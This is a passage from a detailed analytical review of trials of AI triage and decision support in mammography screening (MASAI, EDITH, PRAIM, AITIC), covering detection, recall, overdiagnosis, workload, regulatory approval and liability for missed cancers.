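Gommers and colleagues found that the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), although the difference in interval cancers was not. This is possible because a cancer found at screening raises sensitivity whether or not it would have caused symptoms before the next screen. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points gained therefore come from the additional cancers found at screening, and only 2.1 from the smaller number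 of interval cancers.

Doctors found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, which is probably too large a difference to be due to chance. Many of those extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen or later, and finding them early may well have helped the women, but some might never have been found otherwise.

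### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would not have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She then has treatment that can only harm her, and nobody can tell from her case alone that she was overdiagnosed. Any method that finds more cancers may increase overdiagnosis.

Hernström and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, the type most strongly associated with overdiagnosis, did not increase.

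The increase in invasive cancers is less reassuring. Grade I cancers, which look the least aggressive under a microscope, rose from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. Small, low-grade invasive cancers often grow slowly, so probably not all of them needed treatment.

If the additional detection is useful, large tumours should eventually become rarer. Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 82 invasive tumours of stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 20 mm) and the control group had 96. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Results from the next screening round would be more informative, because women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

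### Triage and marks tested together

MASAI changed at least three things at once. Most women lost their second reader, radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, and they had instructions to recall nearly all of the top 1%. The trial measured the combined effect. Separating routing from the information that readers received would have required four groups:

| | Readers see no AI output | Readers see scores and marks |
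|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every woman | MASAI's control group | Not tested |
| Two readers only for a score of 10 | Not tested | MASAI's AI group |

The scheme never gave a woman more readers than she would have had in the control group, so extra reading can't explain the additional cancers found. They must have come mainly from what the AI showed the radiologists. Radiologists with fewer cases might also have read each one more attentively, but the trial gives no direct evidence of this. A few cancers were probably missed because low-risk mammograms had no second reader, and the published gain of 76 already accounts for that loss.

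In the Dutch study of double reading, the second reader was responsible for finding 82 cancers among 99,013 women. At that rate, removing the second reader for the 48,875 women who scored below 10 would miss about 40 cancers, which is a rough upper limit on the loss. The real loss was probably much smaller, because the AI had selected women who were unlikely to have cancer. The scores and marks may therefore have helped radiologists find between 76 and about 116 more cancers, before allowing for chance. A programme with enough radiologists might find the most cancers by keeping two readers for everyone and showing them the AI's output.

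MASAI had no group in which two readers with AI support read every mammogram, but other studies provide some evidence on that arrangement. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study that used it for every woman. On mammograms, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. The increase in detection is large enough to suggest that AI support could produce MASAI's gain without triage. However, the study compared these women with matched women from earlier years, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

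The gain is smaller where readers don't see the AI's output at first. In the Aberdeen evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, both radiologists read unaided, and a further review followed if the AI's output conflicted with their decision. Detection rose by more than 10%, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. In two studies from Sweden and Hungary that Hernström and colleagues also cite, the AI likewise served more as an additional check, and detection rose by 4–5%. The software differed between these studies, so the way it was used may not fully explain the differences in detection.

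No study cited here tests the other missing combination, in which the AI chooses the number of readers but they see none of its output. This combination matters most to a hospital that wants to use routing to protect readers from bad AI advice. MASAI offered no such protection, because a cancer that the AI scored low went to one radiologist, who knew the score was low, and no second reader checked the decision. The eye-tracking experiment described earlier suggests that readers are worse at finding the cancers that AI misses when they can see its output. MASAI's totals limit how much harm this could have done overall, but larger gains among the marked cancers could hide losses among the low-scoring ones.

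### Would it work elsewhere?

All four sites are in one part of Sweden. They used one manufacturer's mammography machines (GE's Senographe Pristina) and one version of one AI product. Hernström and colleagues list these limits and also note that screening there begins at 40 and that few women are recalled. The trial did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the invited population has an immigrant background.

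The low recall rate may be the most important of these. Without AI, Swedish radiologists recalled 1.9% of women, compared with 3.2% in Norway and 7.5% at first screens in England. They were evidently used to dismissing doubtful findings and kept doing so when the AI flagged them. Readers more inclined to recall women might act on more of the AI's warnings, which could raise the number of healthy women recalled well above 7.

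The radiologists' experience may also matter. Eleven of the sixteen read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had been doing this work for over five years. A single reading by an experienced radiologist is a better substitute for double reading than one by a beginner. With only sixteen readers, the result also depends partly on who they were.

Changing the software would raise the same question again, because the trial tested Transpara version 1.7.0, and a newer version or a competitor's product may not give low scores to the same women. The cutoff of 10 also doesn't correspond to a fixed share of examinations. It was supposed to pick out about a tenth of them but picked out 7.2%.

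### What the saving is worth

MASAI counted readings, not minutes, and switching on marks and checking them takes some time. If assisted readings take about as long as ordinary ones, Norwegian estimates by Hovda and colleagues suggest how much time could be saved. Norway spends 6.5 years of full-time work on reading each year, and cutting that by 44% would save about 2.9 years. MASAI's increase in recalls, 0.15 percentage points, would add about 0.3 years of assessments. The net saving would be between 3% and 4% of the workload of radiologists at the breast centres, which is worth having but would not end a shortage.

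Whether the scheme also saves money depends on the price of the software. The AI group had about 0.92 fewer readings per woman, so the software has to cost less per woman than roughly nine-tenths of a reading to pay for itself, and somewhat less again to cover the additional recalls. Treating more cancers costs money now but may save some later, if doctors catch tumours before they need more expensive treatment. Hernström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that economic analyses based on the trial were under way.

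### Replication in the UK

When Hernström and colleagues published their results, they knew of no other randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, although others were being prepared. EDITH is the largest attempt to test whether a result like MASAI's holds elsewhere. When the government announced the trial in early 2025, BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the start date, but recruitment began only in November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals.

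EDITH has a triage group as well as a group that tests whether AI can replace one of the two readers. Launch coverage can mislead by mentioning only the replacement group, as *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) does in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) confirms that the triage group is still part of the trial.

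In EDITH's triage group, images with a very high AI score will always go to arbitration, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry. In MASAI, the Swedish radiologists could dismiss even the AI's strongest warnings, and usually did. EDITH's rule should make it harder for one reader to dismiss a cancer that the AI has found, but it should also lead to more arbitration.

EDITH randomises clinic days, so all women who attend a clinic on the same day are in the same group. The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre. BBC News reported that there would be five products. Comparing centres would be a poor way to rank the products, because centres also differ in their readers and machines. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will therefore run the products on stored mammograms and compare their accuracy directly.

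Each centre that joins starts with a short set-up phase in which two people read each mammogram and may also consider the AI's result. If the rise in detection during MASAI was partly due to learning, some of that learning should happen in this phase, before the comparison begins.

The standards for success are strict. The researchers chose a difference of 1 cancer per 1,000 women as the smallest that matters, partly on the basis of MASAI's results. Read literally, the registry entry requires an AI group to show a gain of at least that size. An AI group must also show that it adds no more than 2 recalls per 1,000. MASAI would have met neither standard. Its gain in detection was 1.4 per 1,000, but the margin of error ran from 0.5 to 2.3. Its increase in recalls was 1.5 per 1,000, with a margin from slightly below zero to 3.2. EDITH plans to have about 220,000 women in each group, four times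 as many as MASAI, which should roughly halve these margins. (Randomising whole clinic days will give back some of that precision.)

EDITH will not separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing readers the AI's output, because readers in the triage group will know the AI's decision. But it will record how long readers spend on the task, what each route costs, and how many cancers are found at the next screen, which should help answer the questions about workload and overdiagnosis that MASAI did not answer.

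None of this will help with staffing soon. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH's first analysis will cover only detection and recall. A full count of interval cancers is unlikely before the end of 2031 because British women attend screening every three years.

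## Marking the cases the AI is sure of and leaving the rest unmarked

MASAI's radiologists saw a risk score on every mammogram, even when the score was unreliable for that image. A design by the Berlin company Vara, now common in German screening, gives advice only when the score is very low or very high. Vara's researchers call this decision referral. In the large German study of the design, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI determined which readings came with advice but not the number of readers.

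| AI's score | What the radiologist sees first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (about 60% of mammograms) | A "normal" tag in the list of waiting cases | The radiologist reads the images and may overrule the tag |
| In between (nearly 40%) | No advice | The radiologist reads the images unaided |
| Very high (about 1.5%) | No advice | If the radiologist clears the woman, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist keeps or changes the decision |

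Vara calls the warning a safety net. Separate models produce the tag and the warning. The developers tuned the tag model to miss very few cancers and the warning model to raise very few false alarms.

### Why uncertain cases come without advice

In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, AI assistance made radiologists perform worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Decision referral hides those predictions. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) write in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* that the software withholds its classifications of referred cases to avoid biasing the radiologist.

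The warning appears only after a radiologist has searched the images and decided to clear the case, so its mark can't draw attention away from the rest of the breast on the first look. Because the warning never appears when the radiologist has decided to recall, it can only add recalls.

The "normal" tag makes use of automation bias, since radiologists who see it may be less inclined to recall a healthy woman over a doubtful shadow. This is useful if the tag is nearly always right. But if the AI confidently gives a cancer a low score, the radiologist starts with a "normal" tag, which is probably more misleading than no tag.

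A missing tag also gives the radiologist information. In the German study, radiologists found cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 untagged mammograms, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. A radiologist who knows that most mammograms get a tag will be more suspicious of one without it, so it is only roughly true that untagged mammograms are read "unaided".

### The 2022 simulation

In a study that Vara funded, Leibig and colleagues tested the idea on old mammograms from eight German screening sites. They set the lower cutoff so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper cutoff so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. Then they calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided every case outside the two cutoffs and a single radiologist had decided the rest.

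These are the results for two sites whose images the developers had not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Combination, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Combination, set to tag the most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
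| Combination, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the main combination was better on both. Their strengths were complementary, as routing requires, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on cases with very low or very high scores, while cases with scores in between were better left to the radiologists.

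The sensitivities look high because the researchers counted only cancers that screening had found, leaving out those that both radiologists in a pair had missed, including interval cancers. Double reading would therefore score 100% by definition, so the simulation can't show that one radiologist with the AI matches two without it. The other radiologist in the pair had already caught the extra cancers that the combination found.

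The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every tag and every warning. As Leibig and colleagues say, correcting the AI's errors could only improve the results, but radiologists can also reject correct warnings.

### The design in routine screening

The PRAIM study put decision referral into use at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. Vara funded this study too, according to MedTech Dive.

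The AI scored every mammogram, but its output appeared only in Vara's own viewing software. Radiologists could use that viewer or their usual one. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted a report through Vara's viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI.

After statistical adjustment, the results were:

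| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to 21.3%) |
| In situ cancers | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (29.6% to 116.8%) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

Eisemann and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 10% for both detection and recall, and the AI group met it easily. Finding one more cancer per 1,000 women without increasing recalls is a better result than most changes to screening achieve.

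However, more than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ, compared with 23 of 76 in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a larger concern in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that only follow-up can show how much of the increase is useful.

### What happened to the warnings

In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms scored above the warning cutoff. The radiologist had already found 1,726 of them suspicious, so no warning appeared. The warning appeared for the other 2,233, which the radiologist had cleared.

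Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of the warnings and kept it after 1,156. A changed decision sent the case to a consensus meeting, since German programmes hold one whenever either reader is suspicious. The meetings led to the recall of 541 women, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. About one warning in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis this way.

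Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. An accepted warning means that one radiologist changed a decision, but the other may already have flagged the same woman. In Leibig and colleagues' data, a single radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers that the pair found. At that rate, each radiologist would have missed roughly 200 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers, and the other would have caught them. Some of the 204 are probably among those.

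Still, the warnings are the most direct evidence in PRAIM that the AI helped. If all 204 cancers were additional, they would account for 0.8 of the reported gain of 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign women to its groups at random, and the way radiologists chose between viewers nearly spoiled the comparison. Radiologists could see the tags in the list of waiting cases. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer, where a separate tab let them go through these one after another, and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer lacked synchronised zoom for much of the study, and because consensus meetings went more smoothly when everyone had annotated in the same program.

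The AI group therefore got too many easy cases. The researchers learned of the habit from conversations with users during data collection and had to replace their planned analysis.

They used overlap weighting. This method first estimates the probability *e* that each examination would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. It then weights examinations in the AI group by 1 − *e* and those in the control group by *e*, so examinations that were almost certain to be in the group they were in get little weight.

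Suppose that one pair of radiologists reads 20,000 mammograms, half of them tagged normal, and that the AI makes no difference to what they find. They use Vara's viewer for 80% of the tagged mammograms and 30% of the untagged ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 8,000, no cancers | 2,000, no cancers |
| Untagged | 3,000, 42 cancers | 7,000, 98 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000, unweighted | 3.8 | 10.9 |
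| Tagged normal, weighted | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Untagged, weighted | 2,100, 29.4 cancers | 2,100, 29.4 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000, weighted | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Without weights, the AI appears to hide nearly two-thirds of the cancers. Weighting gives the two groups the same mix of cases, which removes this false difference.

### What the weighting can't correct

In PRAIM, the weighting changed the results a great deal. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The recall rate was 16% higher with AI before adjustment, but 2.5% lower after it.

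That reversal must come mostly from adjusting for who read the images. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled more women in general, or worked at sites where more women needed to be recalled. The radiologists' preference for tagged cases can't explain the reversal, because having more easy cases should have lowered the AI group's recall rate. Even among untagged mammograms, radiologists recalled 92 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 70 in the control group.

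That makes the comparison within each set of radiologists crucial. Judging from the published counts, 325 of the study's 547 reader sets (particular combinations of radiologists) contributed to both groups. The others have almost no influence on the result. PRAIM's estimates therefore apply to radiologists who used the AI for only some cases, and may not apply to those who used it for all of them.

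Weighting can balance the groups only on the variables the researchers include. Suppose a radiologist opens an untagged mammogram in Vara's viewer, sees an obvious mass and switches to the old software to prepare for the consensus meeting. The cancer then counts for the control group, and the AI looks less useful than it was. A radiologist who preferred the AI for puzzling images would create a different bias.

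The published counts suggest there may be such imbalances. Among untagged mammograms, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the warning cutoff, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The main adjustment used the normal tag but not the warning cutoff. Differences between reader sets may explain the gap. If they don't, the AI group had about a tenth more of the most suspicious mammograms, which could explain a good part of the increase in detection.

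The figures for aggressive tumours are also odd. High-grade invasive cancers were 29% less common in the AI group, with a confidence interval that just excludes zero. AI at this screen couldn't have prevented cancers that were already there. Either radiologists missed some, or the groups differed, or this is a chance result among many comparisons. (Missing grades were also more common in the AI group.)

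When Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist, the increase in detection stayed at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. They also replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the margin of error on that figure ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias of several points. None of these checks can detect an unrecorded reason for choosing a viewer.

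The control group also had some exposure to AI. A radiologist who looked through Vara's list and then switched viewers already knew which mammograms had no normal tag.

None of this makes it likely that the AI was useless, because its warnings led to cancers being found, and MASAI, which used random assignment, also found an increase in cancer detection. But the size of PRAIM's gain is much less certain than its confidence interval suggests, and the claim about recalls depends almost entirely on the adjustment.

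### Waiting for the interval cancers

PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to confirm the cancers found at screening but too short to count interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned a further analysis after two to three years, which would also examine the 1,156 rejected warnings. Radiologists were dismissing the AI too readily if many of those women later had cancer in the marked area, but they were right to overrule it, and spared healthy women further tests, if hardly any did. The last women in the study attended in February 2023, but no such follow-up appears to have come out by early December 2026.

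Norwegian data give a rough idea of what to expect. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a product that also has one score for clearing examinations and another for flagging them. Only 8.1% of interval cancers were among the 1% of examinations with the highest flagging scores at the previous screen. If interval cancers were as common in Germany as in MASAI's control group, catching that share would mean about 0.14 fewer per 1,000 women, and this assumes that radiologists accept every warning and that every mark is in the right place.

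PRAIM's cutoff was slightly more generous, at 1.5%, but its reported gain was 1.0 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screen or not at all, as was probably also true in MASAI.

### If nobody had read the tagged mammograms

PRAIM did not save any readings, so Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the normal tag had been final. Nobody would have read the tagged mammograms, and no tagged woman would have gone to a consensus meeting or been recalled. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower.

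Leaving the mammograms unread slightly lowers the gain in detection, from 17.6% to 16.7%. The remaining gain carries over from the main comparison, with all its uncertainties. The fall in recalls comes more clearly from leaving the mammograms unread. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and only 20 of them had cancer. Cancelling those recalls would spare nearly 1,900 women further tests.

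Eisemann and colleagues call the scenario "fictitious" because radiologists did read all these mammograms. The calculation subtracts the cancers they found among the tagged cases, but it can't count any they overlooked after seeing the tag. It also assumes they would make the same decisions about the remaining mammograms if they saw only those. Cancer is more than twice as common in that group, and there would be no easy cases in between, so their attention and their willingness to recall might both change. Radiologists already read tagged mammograms faster, so the time saved would be less than 56.7%, perhaps 45%.

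Vara has been less careful, describing the 56.7% in *PRAIM*, its article on the study, as "not a theoretical efficiency gain". Alexander Katalinic, the study's senior author, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI could probably replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal. Replacing one reader would still leave a person looking at every image.

In September 2026, Vara obtained European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study tested a different mode. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately.

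## Leaving low-risk mammograms unread by people

PRAIM's researchers could only calculate what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that software classifies as normal. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this, using the same product as MASAI (Transpara). Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, reported 15% more cancers and 64% fewer readings than with ordinary double reading. AI support helped radiologists find more cancers in the mammograms they read. The reduction in readings came from leaving the other mammograms unread, which missed 11 cancers that double reading found.

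### Two strategies for every woman

Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. Each woman's images went through two strategies in parallel. In one, two radiologists read them without AI. In the other, Transpara scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal and no radiologist looked, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results:

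| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | about 1,501 (4.8%) | about 1,723 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy recalled about 222 more women, with 30 more who had cancer and 192 more who did not. The numbers of women recalled are calculated from the last row.

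Workload fell by 63.6% when measured by the number of readings. The plan in the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, was instead to time 500 cases under each strategy. That would probably have shown a smaller saving.

The extra recalls also use up some of the time saved. Hovda and colleagues estimate that in Norway, 63.6% fewer readings would save about 4.1 years of full-time work annually, while 0.7 percentage points more recalls would take about 1.4 years. The net saving of 2.7 years is hardly more than the 2.6 years that MASAI's results imply, even though a person still read every woman's mammogram in MASAI.

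### Recall failed its test

The researchers set a relative non-inferiority margin of 5%, which for recall meant about 75 more women. Recall rose by 14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. The whole interval is above 5%, so recall was clearly worse than the margin allowed. The paper's abstract states that recall "was not noninferior".

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reported that recall achieved non-inferiority. The radiologist Manisha Bahl (2026) made the same mistake in *Breast Imaging in Focus* and added that the increase in recall was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval excludes zero. Cancer detection did achieve non-inferiority, with a confidence interval from 6.6% to 24.4% more cancers.

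The Córdoba group had expected recalls to fall. AuntMinnieEurope's *Novel research from Spain underlines potential of breast AI* describes their earlier simulation on old examinations, in which a similar scheme reduced recalls by about 17%. With the same reduction in the trial, the AI strategy would have recalled about 1,250 women, but it recalled nearly 40% more. The software version and the details of the scheme differed, but a more likely reason is that the simulation reused decisions radiologists had made without AI. In the trial, radiologists saw the AI's output, and every examination they read had a raised score. CoDoC's results and PRAIM's calculation also reuse old decisions.

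Local rules may also have contributed. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Córdoba's programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration, so a woman is recalled if either radiologist wants it. One radiologist acting on an AI mark is therefore enough for a recall, whereas in Sweden a meeting could still have dismissed the mark.

### The cancers each strategy missed

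| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading found it | 174 | 24 |
| Double reading missed it | 54 | Unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only double reading found, 11 had scores of 1 to 7, so nobody in the AI strategy looked at them. Two radiologists with AI support read the other 13 and cleared them. Automation bias may explain some of the 13, but any repeat reading would miss a few cancers that an earlier one had found. The trial had no second unaided reading to show how many.

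In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

Even the fair comparison doesn't show that leaving mammograms unread is harmless, because all 54 additional cancers were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support. On these data, a programme that kept that support and also had two unaided radiologists read the low-scoring examinations would have found 239 cancers (228 plus 11).

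Finding the additional cancers may also be less valuable than their number suggests. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, which implies about 16 and 14 more, respectively. Nearly half of the net gain was therefore in situ, a larger share than in MASAI. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade invasive cancers. Early detection will have helped some of these women, but others may have been overdiagnosed.

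### Mammography and tomosynthesis gave different results

In digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. That is about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls, nearly all of the trial's increase in both. In tomosynthesis, detection and recall hardly changed, while readings fell by 65.5%. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* therefore wrongly calls the results consistent across the two imaging methods.

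The cancers cleared unread followed the opposite pattern:

| | Cleared unread | Cancers among them that double reading found | Per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mammography | about 10,760 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Tomosynthesis | about 9,150 | 9 | 1.0 |

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 100. Differences between the women probably don't explain it, because they were randomly assigned to one kind of imaging or the other, according to the registration as listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

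The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, in which case a programme should clear only ordinary mammograms unread. But tomosynthesis also shows radiologists some cancers that overlapping tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram, so they may have been better able to spot the software's mistakes. If so, the software could have missed just as many cancers on ordinary mammograms, and the figure for those is low partly because the radiologists missed them too. The trial can't distinguish these explanations.

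### How many cancers are in the unread group?

Eleven cancers in 19,917 examinations is 0.55 per 1,000, or about 1 in 1,800. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.28 to 0.99 per 1,000 (about 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 1,000). The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences in software, machines or women between programmes.

The true number of cancers among the cleared women is probably higher than 11, because the trial could count only those that double reading found. If interval cancers were as common in Córdoba as in MASAI's control group, about 55 of the 31,301 women would have had one. If Transpara's score had no power to predict these cancers, 64 percent of them, or 35, would be in the cleared group. The score surely has some predictive power, so the number should be lower than 35, but 11 interval cancers in the cleared group would be enough to double the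 count.

Double reading also missed these later cancers, so they don't count as harm from leaving the mammograms unread. Any estimate of how likely a cleared woman is to have cancer should still include them. The 11 cancers are a better measure of the harm from leaving mammograms unread, but even that count may overstate it, since some of them might have been found at the next screen without a worse outcome.

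Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. AI triage could have removed about 70% of human reading in that study while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That share is lower than in Córdoba, where the 11 missed cancers were 5.6% of those that double reading found, but chance could explain the difference.

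### What a paired design gains and loses

In AITIC, each woman was her own control, so differences between groups of women can't explain the results. Pairing also makes a trial much better at detecting a difference between strategies. The 174 cancers that both strategies found don't affect the comparison, which depends only on the 54 found by just one strategy and the 24 found by just the other. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. If two separate groups of 31,301 women had yielded 228 and 198 cancers, chance could easily have explained the difference. A trial with separate groups would have needed about 170,000 women in each to be as convincing.

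People read every woman's mammogram in the trial. If Transpara cleared a woman with a visible cancer, the two unaided radiologists could still recall her, as they did in the 11 cases. This made the trial ethically easier to run, but because every woman had the protection of both strategies, it is impossible to tell how many interval cancers there would have been under each one alone. MASAI could compare interval cancers because it assigned each woman to one strategy.

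Follow-up could still answer part of the question. Córdoba screens women every two years, so the last participants were due back in January 2026. Counting the cancers diagnosed since then among women with scores of 1 to 7 would show how many both strategies had missed.

MASAI's control group could provide a second estimate. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to run the same software on the control group's mammograms. Since the researchers already know which of those women had interval cancers, they could then count the cancers that would have been missed if no person had read the low-scoring mammograms.

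### Approval to use the software alone

Neither company has both trial evidence and regulatory approval for leaving mammograms unread by people. ScreenPoint Medical has trial evidence for its software, Transpara, but its disclaimer states that neither the American clearance nor the European certificate covers autonomous use. Transpara is approved to help physicians while they read. Vara's software is approved for autonomous use, but people read every mammogram in the PRAIM study.

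The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) reports that the certificate covers only organised screening, so the software can't clear women who come to a clinic with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. A monitoring system tracks changes in the machines and in cancer detection and recall, and returns a site to full human reading if the figures go outside set limits.

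Those figures would be slow to reveal the most important error, a missed cancer, because a cancer missed on a mammogram that nobody reads can't show up in the daily detection statistics. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations. But in a group like Córdoba's, reading a tenth of the 19,917 cleared examinations would turn up about one cancer, so it would take years to notice that the rate of missed cancers had doubled.

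Vara presents this monitoring as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The Next Web points out that the requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. Supervising a system's overall performance is also different from having a person check each result, and a programme should not tell women that they are the same.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business, also call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme adopts the scheme. A radiologist will notice if a mammogram is blurred or cuts off part of the breast, but software that only looks for cancer might give the same image a low score. The trial excluded women with breast implants or suspicious symptoms, so a programme would have to identify them and send them to a radiologist whatever their score.

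### Radiation and screening rules

Approval allows a device to be sold for a particular purpose, but it does not require or even authorise a screening programme to use it that way. Vara acknowledges that some of its customers' national guidelines prohibit clearing mammograms that no person has read. The European Commission's guidelines advise against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, so they are unlikely to support using no reader at all.

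Radiation law is another obstacle, because mammograms use X-rays. The EU's Basic Safety Standards Directive makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical exposure, including evaluating the result. Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that every exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. Both sets of rules assign tasks to people. A programme might argue that a named radiologist can take responsibility for the software's results in bulk, but it would need the regulator's agreement before relying on that argument.

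The American rules are more explicit. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a qualified physician must interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that physician. Leaving mammograms unread by people would therefore require a change in federal rules as well as clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

Britain is moving more cautiously. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes EDITH as a test of replacing the second reader with AI, so the trial won't provide direct evidence on clearing mammograms that no person has read.

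### Who is responsible for a missed cancer

When a radiologist misses a cancer, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If no radiologist read the mammogram, there is no obvious person to judge by that standard. The patient might instead sue the screening programme, for adopting the scheme or choosing the cutoff, or the AI's manufacturer.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which countries must apply from December 9, 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed cancer would not necessarily prove a defect. If the manufacturer had disclosed that its software misses about 1 in 1,800, a court might decide that it had worked as described. British law is less clear, because the Consumer Protection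 Act dates from 1987 and may not cover software supplied as a download or an online service.

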